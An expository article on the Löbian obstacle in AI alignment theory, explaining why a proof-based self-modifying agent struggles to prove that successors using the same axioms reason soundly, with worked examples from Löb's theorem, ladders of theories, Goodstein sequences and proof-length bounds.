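# How Self-Modifying AI Agents Can Trust the Successors They Build: Logical Requirements and Choice of Axioms

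## Agents that build successors, and the logic needed to describe them

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own program, including the part that chooses its actions. Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers has studied how such an agent could tell a good change from a bad one. In much of their work, they use mathematical logic, assuming that the agent requires a proof before it changes anything and working out which proofs it can find. Their main result is that an agent reasoning from a fixed set of axioms has great difficulty proving that other agents with the same axioms, including its own future self, will reason correctly.

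### Parent and successor

Suppose an agent replaces ten lines of its planning code. The program that runs afterward is different from the one that approved the change. Before approving it, the agent had to determine whether the new program would serve the old program's goals, the same question it would face if it wrote a separate agent from scratch. The theory therefore treats a modified future self as a successor and the agent that approves it as the parent. Even an agent that leaves its code alone has a successor in this sense, namely the same program running an hour later.

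An agent cannot judge a more capable successor by working out what it will do. The entry *Vingean reflection* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. If they could have worked out its moves unaided, they could have played at its level themselves. But they knew how it searched the tree of moves and replies, and this justified their abstract belief that its moves would aim at winning.

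An AI that builds a successor is in the same position as its programmers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the parent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter than the parent. This is called the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The parent can instead hope to establish a general statement, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have shown that the action is safe". In Arbital's phrasing, the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers such as "for every action".

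Logic suits such general statements because a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. Soares and Fallenstein also give a practical reason to start with logic. Engineers who need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, often use formal logical systems. An agent about to build something smarter than itself may want a comparable standard for that one decision, even if it handles everything else with rough probabilities.

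### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A mechanical test can determine whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers. PA starts from 0 and an operation that leads from each number x to the next one, x′. Two of its axioms define addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Others define multiplication. PA also has an induction rule: if a property holds for 0, and holds for x′ whenever it holds for x, then it holds for every number. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a far stronger theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics. An agent's base theory, written T, is the theory it uses to prove things.

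A proof in T is a list of sentences, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Here is a complete proof that 1 + 1 = 2, with 1 written as 0′ and 2 as 0′′:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second addition axiom.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, by the first.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0′′, from putting line 2 into line 1.

A program can check these lines by matching symbols, without understanding what a number is. Finding a proof may take ingenuity or a very long search, but checking one is mechanical, so a parent can accept a proof from a source it does not trust at all.

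To reason about a successor that proves things, the parent needs sentences about proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write such sentences in arithmetic. He assigned a code number to every formula and every list of formulas, so that "the number p codes a proof of φ" becomes a statement about numbers, which a computer can check for any particular p. Logicians write □φ for "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ in T", or "φ is provable in T" in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because the three lines above are a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 and have a code number.

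Having a proof of φ is different from knowing □φ. Whenever T proves φ, T also proves □φ, because the proof can be exhibited. The trouble in this subject comes from inferring φ from □φ.

### Claims about programs

A never-claim, which logicians call a Π1 statement, is a statement that something checkable never happens. An example is "this program never sends the command to open both valves", where the program controls a furnace. Anyone can test this for a given number of steps by running the program that long, but the claim covers every number of steps. A halting claim, or Σ1 statement, is a statement that something checkable happens at some time, such as "this search ends".

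Every true halting claim has a proof, even in theories much weaker than PA, because the record of running the program until the event occurs can be turned into a proof. T can likewise refute every false never-claim, since a violation occurs after finitely many steps. But a true never-claim may have no proof in T. The furnace program, for example, may behave forever even though T cannot prove that it will. This is unfortunate for safety work, where much of what one wants to know is a never-claim.

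□φ is also a halting claim about a program that tries p = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when p codes a proof of φ.

T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Since 0 = 1 contradicts the axioms, one can write consistency as ¬□(0 = 1). This is a never-claim, because it means that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 goes on forever. Adding the axiom 1 + 1 = 3 to PA makes it inconsistent, since the new theory still proves 1 + 1 = 2, hence 2 = 3, hence 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent that acts on its proofs could prove "this rewrite is safe" for every rewrite, including unsafe ones.

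Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. T is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers. A sound theory is consistent because it cannot prove 0 = 1, which is false. A consistent theory never proves a false never-claim, since it would also prove the refutation and so contradict itself. But it can prove a false halting claim, as an example below shows.

T has no single sentence for "everything T proves is true", because the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The nearest substitute is a collection of sentences, one for each φ:

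□φ → φ

The soundness schema for a theory T, which logicians call a reflection principle, is the collection of all sentences of the form □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ"). Some of these sentences are trivial. For example, T can prove □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2 because it already proves 1 + 1 = 2. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, this sentence is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent.

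### What a theory cannot prove about itself

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal theory T that contains elementary arithmetic does not prove ¬□(0 = 1). An inconsistent theory does prove it, because it proves every sentence. A proof in T of T's own consistency would therefore show that T is inconsistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem limits what T can derive and leaves open whether people can establish T's consistency by other means. For example, ZF proves that PA is consistent. The theorem also depends on how one expresses "provable". In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts φ as provable only if some proof of φ has no proof of φ's negation with a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, the variant picks out the same sentences as the box, yet T can prove that 0 = 1 is not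 provable in Rosser's sense. But to follow what its successor will conclude, a parent needs the ordinary rules for reasoning about proofs (for example, if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B), and Rosser's predicate must break at least one of them.

PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. If this theory were contradictory, PA would prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. So the new theory is consistent, provided PA is. But it proves the false claim that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA halts.

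A theory can include a false statement about numbers without contradiction because the axioms of PA fit more than one structure. The intended structure, the standard model, contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nonstandard models also contain extra elements that cannot be reached by counting from 0. In a model of the theory just described, some element satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of 0 = 1". It must be one of the extra elements, because PA proves for each ordinary number that it does not satisfy the formula. In that model, "the search ends" means that it ends after a nonstandard number of steps, which no real computer will ever complete. A parent with such axioms could approve a successor because "the search ends", even though the search would run forever.

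A parent agent that reasons in T builds a successor that also reasons in T and acts only when it has proved its action safe. The parent would like to argue that the successor reasons as the parent does, that this reasoning is sound, and that the successor's conclusions are therefore true. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as the pattern of reasoning one would want from a self-improving agent. The claim that the reasoning is sound is the soundness schema for T, asserted inside T. The second theorem shows that T cannot prove even the instance of this schema that amounts to T's consistency. Löb's theorem, covered in the next section, shows that T cannot prove the instance for any sentence it does not already prove.

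The parent could verify each of the successor's proofs as it appeared, but before approving the successor it needs to know that all possible proofs would be valid. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, an online forum post about this difficulty, made the same distinction about an agent that modifies itself.

### From the Gödel machine to a research agenda

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave proof-based self-modification a precise form. It describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite will bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Schmidhuber acknowledged that such a machine must skip improvements whose value it cannot prove, for instance because its axioms are too weak. This did not trouble him much, because he argued that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists.

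In October 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised a different difficulty on a mailing list. Before a Gödel machine could switch to a new proof checker, he wrote, it would have to prove that if the checker accepts P, then P. This is the soundness schema again, with the checker in place of the box. Two other participants thought this requirement was too strong. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested the weaker condition that whenever the new checker accepts P, either P is true or the old checker would have accepted it too. Wei Dai answered that the purpose of a new prover is speed, so the machine need only show that the old and new provers prove the same theorems.

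Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, replied that doing the same thing faster is not necessarily an improvement. If a machine's starting program keeps pressing a button that gives it a painful shock, a version that runs twice as fast delivers twice the shocks. To count a faster copy as a gain, the machine must already assume that the original works, and Yudkowsky did not see how to build in that assumption without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems. He sketched a repair in which the machine tests a new checker only for agreement with the old one and uses expected utility for everything else. But this would hardwire parts of a machine that was supposed to be able to rewrite all of itself. It would also do little for an agent that wanted to compare different kinds of mathematics, which he thought was the deep problem.

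Dai's point was a good one, and it came up again. Yudkowsky made what he called the AI reflection problem the main subject of his talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit. In the discussion under *AI reflection problem*, someone asked why he was still talking about it seven years after Dai had solved it. One reply was that a Gödel machine does avoid some of the difficulty by comparing its new design directly with its old one, but that this creates an odd asymmetry. The machine might become a certain agent through its self-improvement routine yet refuse to build the same agent by any other means. Another commenter proposed leaving the proof-searching program fixed and letting it rewrite only the program that acts. This is simpler as long as the acting program can never reach the hardware that runs the fixed one. If it can, the fixed program still has to reason about changes to itself.

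Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, took as its central case agents that build similar agents. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which an agent approves a successor much like itself, with similar goals, and the successor does the same. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of an early draft, the two refined the work at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, the first with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. By then the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

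The following year, MIRI's researchers connected this line of work to Schmidhuber's. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that, much like a Gödel machine, approve a change to themselves only if they have a proof that it is safe. Under certain assumptions about the outside world, these agents can justify minor modifications that leave most of their architecture intact, the kind one would expect to be most common. MIRI's 2014 research agenda, the *Agent Foundations* report by the same two researchers, then listed the "Löbian obstacle" among its open technical problems. This is the problem of how agents can gain very high confidence in agents that reason in similar ways, without falling into paradoxes of self-reference.

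None of these researchers expected real AI systems to act only on formal proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered their proof-based agent as a simplified test case, not as a design, and did not claim that Gödel's theorems would stand in the way of building AI. MIRI's *New report*, which introduced a 2015 survey of the field by Fallenstein and Soares, defends the model on the modest grounds that formal proof appeared to be the best formal model then available of reasoning about a successor in the abstract. Soares and Fallenstein had noted in 2014 that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, so having agents use probabilities may not remove the difficulty.

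## How a parent tries to prove its successor safe, and why Löb's theorem blocks it

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, the successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves its goal G, and it does nothing if it finds no proof. T includes axioms about the machine and its surroundings as well as axioms about numbers. The agent either fully achieves G or fails.

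The parent has the same goal and also acts only on proofs in T. One action it is considering is building the successor. It cannot prove that this will reach G, because the successor might not find a proof. But a successor that does nothing also does no damage, so the parent tries to prove the weaker claim that building the successor either reaches G or disturbs nothing.

### The parent's argument

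Write Good(b) for "taking action b reaches G". The parent would like to reason as follows, inside T:

1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof of Good(b) in T.
2. So if the successor takes b, then □Good(b).
3. For every action b, □Good(b) → Good(b).
4. So if the successor takes b, it reaches G.
5. If the successor takes no action, it disturbs nothing.
6. So building the successor reaches G or disturbs nothing.

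The parent can establish steps 1, 2 and 5 by inspecting the successor. For example, it can confirm that the motors get power only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. The argument satisfies the Vingean principle because b appears only in statements about all actions. If the successor is to build further agents, its rule must also allow actions that either reach G or disturb nothing, and the same argument works with this weaker standard throughout.

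Step 3 takes the parent from "provable" to "true". It uses a slightly stronger form of the soundness schema, which logicians call uniform reflection. Instead of a separate sentence for each φ, uniform reflection is a single statement about all actions, including ones the parent has never considered.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the argument with an example in which the successor can write a number into each of two registers. If the numbers have sum 8 and product 12, the payoff is $20. Leaving the registers alone pays $0, and writing any other pair loses $1,000. The goal is to earn the $20, so Good(x, y) amounts to "x + y = 8 and x · y = 12".

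The answer is 2 and 6, but suppose the parent has not worked that out. The successor might find the pair by trial and error or by solving t² − 8t + 12 = 0, and the parent doesn't need to know which. By steps 1 and 2, T proves that any pair the successor writes has the right sum and product. By step 3, the pair does have them. The parent concludes that it will end up with $20 or $0 and will not lose $1,000.

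Step 3 is trivial for the pair 2 and 6, because T proves that they have the right sum and product. The pair 3 and 5 has the right sum, but its product is 15, not 12. Since T refutes Good(3, 5), step 3 for this pair amounts to T's consistency, as the schema did for 0 = 1, and T cannot prove its own consistency. The parent can see that 3 times 5 is not 12, but it cannot rule out that its successor will "prove" otherwise and lose $1,000.

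In an example this small, the parent can easily avoid the problem by requiring the successor to multiply the two numbers and check the result before writing them. PA proves that the usual multiplication procedure is correct for all inputs, so the parent no longer has to reason about what is provable. This works whenever a fixed test can distinguish good actions from bad ones. But a parent mostly wants a capable successor for questions that have no such test, such as whether a new furnace program will ever open both valves. For those questions, a proof may be the only evidence the successor can get.

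### Löb's theorem, line by line

The failure at 3 and 5 is a case of Löb's theorem. For any sentence φ, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 in answer to Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses that the hypothesis concerns what the theory proves about itself, not what people believe about it.

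The proof of the theorem uses three facts about the box, known as the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 and D2 state two earlier rules in symbols. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, and it is the hardest of the three to prove. The proof has to describe formulas, proofs and proof checking in the language of arithmetic, and then show within arithmetic that these descriptions behave properly.

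The remaining ingredient is a sentence that refers to itself. By a result called the diagonal lemma, for any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to "my own code number has this property". Applied to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then φ", the lemma gives a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ)

In words, L is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

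1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by the supposition.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the definition of L.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

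The first seven lines hold for every φ, including false ones, and cause no problem. The supposition enters only at line 8, which is step 3 of the parent's argument applied to a single action. If T could prove step 3, it could prove line 8 with "3 · 5 = 12" as φ, and four lines later it would prove that 3 · 5 = 12. When φ is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The parent can therefore use step 3 only for actions it can already prove good, and it does not need a successor's judgment for those. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot "trust itself except when it already knows the answer".

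Weakening D3 is not enough in general to avoid the theorem, since *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves a version of Löb's theorem from a weakened D3. Moving from arithmetic to another logic is not enough by itself either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science relies, also satisfy the three conditions. Logics of knowledge usually also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the counterpart of step 3. With this assumption, they become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences.

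A parent cannot replace step 3 with some other general law about provability. Robert Solovay proved that the general laws the box obeys in a sound theory such as PA are exactly those derivable in a system called GL, which consists of ordinary propositional logic, D1, D2 and Löb's theorem in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked Solovay's theorem, the three derivability conditions and Gödel's second theorem by computer, working entirely within arithmetic. Earlier computer-checked proofs of Gödel's second theorem had assumed some of the needed facts as axioms or had used finite sets in place of numbers.

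Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, attributes the difficulty to delegation. Accepting another agent's judgment that a particular action is permissible is easier than giving it general permission to act, because general permission also covers judgments it has not yet made. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first only has to accept judgments about particular actions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean not allowing changes to some parts of its code, as in the forum proposal to keep the proof-searching program fixed.

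### The ladder of theories

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove it. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, in the uniform form that step 3 requires. A parent that reasons in T+1 can carry out all six steps for a successor that reasons in T, because step 3 is an axiom of T+1. If T is sound, T+1 is sound too, since the new axioms are true. T+2 is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on.

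A parent that reasons in T+5 can build a successor that reasons in T+4, which can build one that reasons in T+3, and so on. The fifth successor reasons in T and can no longer prove step 3 for T. Löb's theorem prevents a parent that reasons in T+5 from building a successor that also reasons in T+5. The parent cannot build one that reasons in T+6 either, because T+6 proves everything that T+5 proves, so trusting T+6 would mean trusting T+5 as well.

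The number of descendants is still limited if the parent starts very high, even above all the finite rungs. Let T+ω be the theory that contains the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on for every finite rung. A parent that reasons in T+ω can trust a successor on any finite rung, but it has to choose one. If it chooses rung one million, that successor can have at most a million descendants.

The next theory, T+(ω+1), adds the soundness schema for T+ω, and the sequence continues from there. The theories are labeled with ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Alan Turing and later Solomon Feferman studied such sequences for their own sake.

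Every chain of successors on the ladder ends, however high it starts, because each successor must stand on a lower rung than its parent and ordinals cannot descend forever. An infinite descending sequence of ordinals would have no smallest member, but every nonempty collection of ordinals has one. A chain might go from ω·2 to ω+7, then through six more successors to ω+1, then to ω, then to some finite rung, which has only finitely many rungs below it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find infinite descending sequences of theories in which each trusts the next, but those theories are not on this ladder.

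The descent may be able to continue below T. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* mentions that ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. An agent that uses all of ZFC could therefore justify a degree of trust in a weaker successor that uses only finitely many of those axioms.

A parent could start on rung 10^100, and no physical machine will ever modify itself that many times, so the chain is long enough for a single line of successors. But two agents on the same rung still can't trust each other's proofs. An agent also can't approve an upgrade that makes it faster and leaves its mathematics unchanged, which is probably the kind of upgrade it would want most often. And it loses some mathematical strength with every step down.

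### What a successor can no longer prove

Goodstein sequences give a concrete case of this loss. A sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 in this expression with 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on.

Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins as follows:

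| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The terms keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0. The number of steps this takes has more than 120 million digits.

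The last column shows why the sequence ends. Replacing the base with ω turns each term into an ordinal. Changing the base from 3 to 4 leaves this ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. So the ordinals decrease at every step even as the terms grow, and ordinals cannot decrease forever. Every chain of successors on the ladder ends for the same reason.

Goodstein proved in this way that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. PA does prove it for each starting number separately, because each case, such as "the sequence from 4 reaches 0", is a true halting claim. PA even proves that it has a proof for every starting number n. But it cannot get from "for every n, it is provable that the sequence from n reaches 0" to "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0".

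PA+1 has that step as an axiom, so it proves Goodstein's theorem. (This requires the uniform form of the schema, since a separate axiom for each sentence would not be enough.) If a parent using PA+1 builds a successor using PA, the successor therefore cannot prove a theorem that the parent can. Suppose that a program asks the operator for a number, runs the Goodstein sequence from it, and then shuts the furnace valve. The parent can prove that the valve will always shut eventually. The successor can prove this for any particular number but has no single proof that covers every number.

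No engineer would write that program, and PA can prove that most procedures people use will finish. Still, each time an agent replaces itself in the hope of becoming more capable, it gives up some general theorems about which programs finish. For example, T+2 can prove that certain processes always end but T+1 cannot, and these processes typically run even longer than Goodstein's.

### Accepting "provably provable"

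Someone who is confident that T is sound can propose a different repair, which is to let the parent stop at step 2, where it has shown that every action of the successor is provably good. By soundness, if T proves □Good(b), then □Good(b) is true, so T proves Good(b), and b is a good action.

This works for one generation. But suppose a grandparent wants to build this parent. The parent acts when T proves □Good(b), so the most the grandparent can show about the parent's actions is □□Good(b), or "provably provably good". The grandparent's rule must therefore accept two boxes, and the rule of the agent before it must accept three. An agent whose rule accepts at most n boxes can have about n generations of descendants, so the limit again falls with each generation.

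Suppose, then, that the rule accepts any number of boxes. Write □ᵏ for k boxes in a row. An agent may now take action b if T proves "for some k, □ᵏGood(b)", and every generation can follow this same rule. When the parent examines its successor, it finds that for every action b the successor takes,

□(for some k, □ᵏGood(b))

To approve the successor, it needs

for some k, □ᵏGood(b)

The claim that a suitable k exists is now inside the outer box. The parent knows that T proves this claim, but T could prove it even if no ordinary number were suitable. As with the false halting claims above, the only "k" might be one of the extra elements in a nonstandard model. To remove the outer box, the parent would need the soundness schema for this kind of statement, but Löb's theorem rules that schema out.

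### A rule that refers to itself

Instead of counting boxes, one could define an acceptable action in terms of acceptability itself. By the diagonal lemma there is a property OK for which T proves, for every action b,

OK(b) ↔ Good(b) or □OK(b)

An action is OK if it is good, or if T proves that it is OK. An agent takes an action b only if it has a proof of OK(b), the statement that b is OK. This looks safe at first, because if T proves an action OK, there should be a reason, and tracing the reasons back should lead to a proof that the action is good.

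With this rule, the parent gets step 3 immediately, because T proves □OK(b) → OK(b) from the definition. But by Löb's theorem, with OK(b) as φ, T then proves OK(b) for every action b. An agent with this rule can therefore prove that writing 3 and 5 into the registers is OK, and it will accept a loss of $1,000 as readily as a gain of $20. It never does any tracing back, because the twelve-line proof does not depend on whether b is good.

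This failure is worse than those of the other repairs. An agent that runs out of rungs or boxes stops building successors, but an agent with this rule approves every successor, even if T is sound.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Real agents have limited time to search for proofs, and Löb's proof doesn't account for this. The trouble may come from allowing proofs of unlimited length. We write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols" and limit each of the successor's proofs to k symbols.

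For any particular k and φ, T does prove □ₖφ → φ. If φ has a proof within the budget, T proves φ. If it has none, T can refute □ₖφ by checking every string of at most k symbols. So the parent could justify step 3 for each action of a successor with a fixed budget, but this method requires it to look through every proof the successor might find. That violates the Vingean principle, because the parent would have done all of the successor's thinking in advance. The number of strings to check also grows exponentially with k.

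A parent would rather have one argument that covers all budgets. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, shows what goes wrong with that. Let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose that T proves, for all k above some fixed number,

□ₖφ(k) → φ(k)

Then for every sufficiently large k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. If φ(k) is "3 · 5 = 12", which does not depend on k, then T proves 3 · 5 = 12. A consistent T therefore cannot give a single proof that all successors with large budgets are right in what they prove. In a blog post about the result, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that infinite computing resources did not cause the strange behavior of agents that reason about themselves, and he suspected that this behavior might not be confined to formal logic.

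The theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose a program reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate when k is large, even though each requires proof of the other's cooperation. Let φ(k) be "both copies cooperate". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so φ(k) is true. T can prove this implication, so by Critch's theorem φ(k) has a short enough proof once k is large, which both copies find. The step from "provable" to "true" is legitimate here because the programs make φ(k) true by acting on the proof, whereas a successor cannot make 3 · 5 equal 12 by anything it does.

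Critch had assumed that T can confirm a proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to that of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives the theorem without that assumption for a concrete system based on PA. It proves a weaker bound, in which the length of the second proof grows as a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first, and shows that this bound is enough. The whole development was checked by computer.

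Instead of searching every string or finding one argument for all budgets, the parent can prove consistency up to a fixed proof length. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols in T ends in a contradiction. This is nearly all the parent needs in the register example, because if the successor found a proof that 3 · 5 = 12, adding the short refutation would produce a contradiction only slightly longer than that proof. For every fixed n, T proves Con(n). According to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026), the length of the proof need only grow polynomially with n. The proof can be this short because T can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for all sentences at once, and can use that definition to reason about short proofs in general.

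Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák also proved a lower limit. For some fixed ε greater than 0, any proof of Con(n) must have at least about n^ε symbols once n is large. Gödel's second theorem follows. If T proved "for every n, Con(n)", we could prove each Con(n) by substituting the number n, which takes only about log n symbols to write. For large n, that proof would be shorter than the lower limit allows.

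So a parent can vouch for a successor with a limited budget, at least on questions as simple as the registers, if its own budget allows a long enough proof. It is unclear whether it can do so for a successor with about the same budget, because that depends on whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols, which Duclaux and colleagues identify as an open problem. If the proof must be much longer than n, each successor needs a smaller budget than its parent, and since budgets are whole numbers, the chain ends as it did on the ladder. A parent that wants a more capable successor would presumably want to give it a larger budget.

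Duclaux and colleagues also use a small program to show that proving a search fails can require a longer proof than any the search covers. The program looks for a proof in T, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, and T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, no such proof exists and the program defects. T can prove that it defects, but only with a proof of more than k symbols.

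Nobody yet knows good numerical values for these limits. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of φ can be when □φ → φ has a proof of k symbols. If an agent's designers had added step 3 to its axioms, the answer would give an idea of how long its proofs could become before one of them proved "3 · 5 = 12". The derivation above has only twelve lines, but lines 2 and 11 would take up most of the proof if written out in full, since each requires a proof that another proof exists.

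## What a successor is required to preserve

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper combines three design principles that together produce the Löbian obstacle. An agent that gives up any one of them can avoid the obstacle.

Under the Vingean principle, the successor's actions appear in the parent's argument only inside quantifiers. Under the tiling principle, the successor has the same architecture as the parent, and whatever justifies running the parent also justifies running the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses "tiling" more broadly, for any properties that agents maintain over time. Under the naturalistic principle, the agent judges a change to itself by the same rule as any other action, because its hardware and code are part of the world it acts on.

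### Giving up one of the principles

A parent that ignores the Vingean principle can work out in advance everything its successor might do, so it never needs step 3, the move from "provable" to "true". Game theorists reason this way when they use backward induction, which finds the best final move for every possible situation, then the best move before that, and so on back to the present. However, this approach only works if the successor is no smarter than its parent.

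Fallenstein and Soares argue in their 2015 survey *Vingean Reflection* that theorists should focus on formal models that respect this principle. According to MIRI's summary, they find that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, does not respect it. Such an agent can calculate the expected utility of building a successor only if it already knows what the successor will do in each situation.

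A parent that ignores the tiling principle can build a successor unlike itself. If the parent reasons in T+1, it might build an agent that reasons in T, or a simple multiplying device that proves nothing. Either may be safe. But the agent that reasons in T cannot reuse its parent's argument to trust a successor of its own, because it lacks the axiom that argument relied on. An agent that hopes to improve itself many times would need a new justification at every step.

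To drop the naturalistic principle, designers can give the agent separate rules for external actions, which affect the world, and internal actions, which replace its own program:

- Take an external action b only with a proof in T of Good(b).
- Replace the current program with a program q only with a proof in T that q follows both of these rules.

The parent can meet the second rule by reading q's code and confirming that q checks proofs before it does anything. The parent never has to show that q's external actions will be good, so it does not need step 3, and q can approve its own replacement in the same way. If T is sound, every program in the sequence follows the rules, and all their external actions are good. Only the designers, reasoning from outside, can make this last argument, because the agent cannot prove it in T.

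The split rule also depends on a clear distinction between internal and external actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives two awkward cases. A humanoid robot could plug itself into a computer terminal and patch its own code, and a Mars rover could damage its computer by driving into a rock. Both are movements in the outside world that change the agent's program. If typing in the patch counts as external, the robot needs a proof that the result will be good, which Löb's theorem blocks when the patched program reasons in T. The robot would then refuse to type in a program that it would adopt through its internal routine. Internal actions also have outside effects. A new program might run the processor so hot that it starts a fire, and a parent could approve that program under the second rule without considering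 the risk of fire.

### Four tests for a solution

A construction might get past Löb's theorem and still leave the agent with an odd view of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper suggests four tests:

1. However long the chain of successors, trust never falls below T.
2. An agent that believes each case of a general claim also believes the general claim.
3. The agent trusts a program that it recognizes as its own source code.
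4. The agent trusts an outside prover that runs T as much as it trusts its own proofs in T.

The ladder of theories fails on strength, since a chain that has descended to T can continue only below it.

No consistent T can literally meet the demand about general claims. For each number p, T proves that p does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but T does not prove that no number codes such a proof. This kind of gap can limit trust, since an agent might be able to approve a successor with a proof limit of k symbols for each particular k, yet be unable to approve the design for all k. It would be worse if the agent could prove that each particular action of its successor is safe and also that some action is unsafe. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" has this defect, because it proves for each particular number that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, and also proves that some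 number does.

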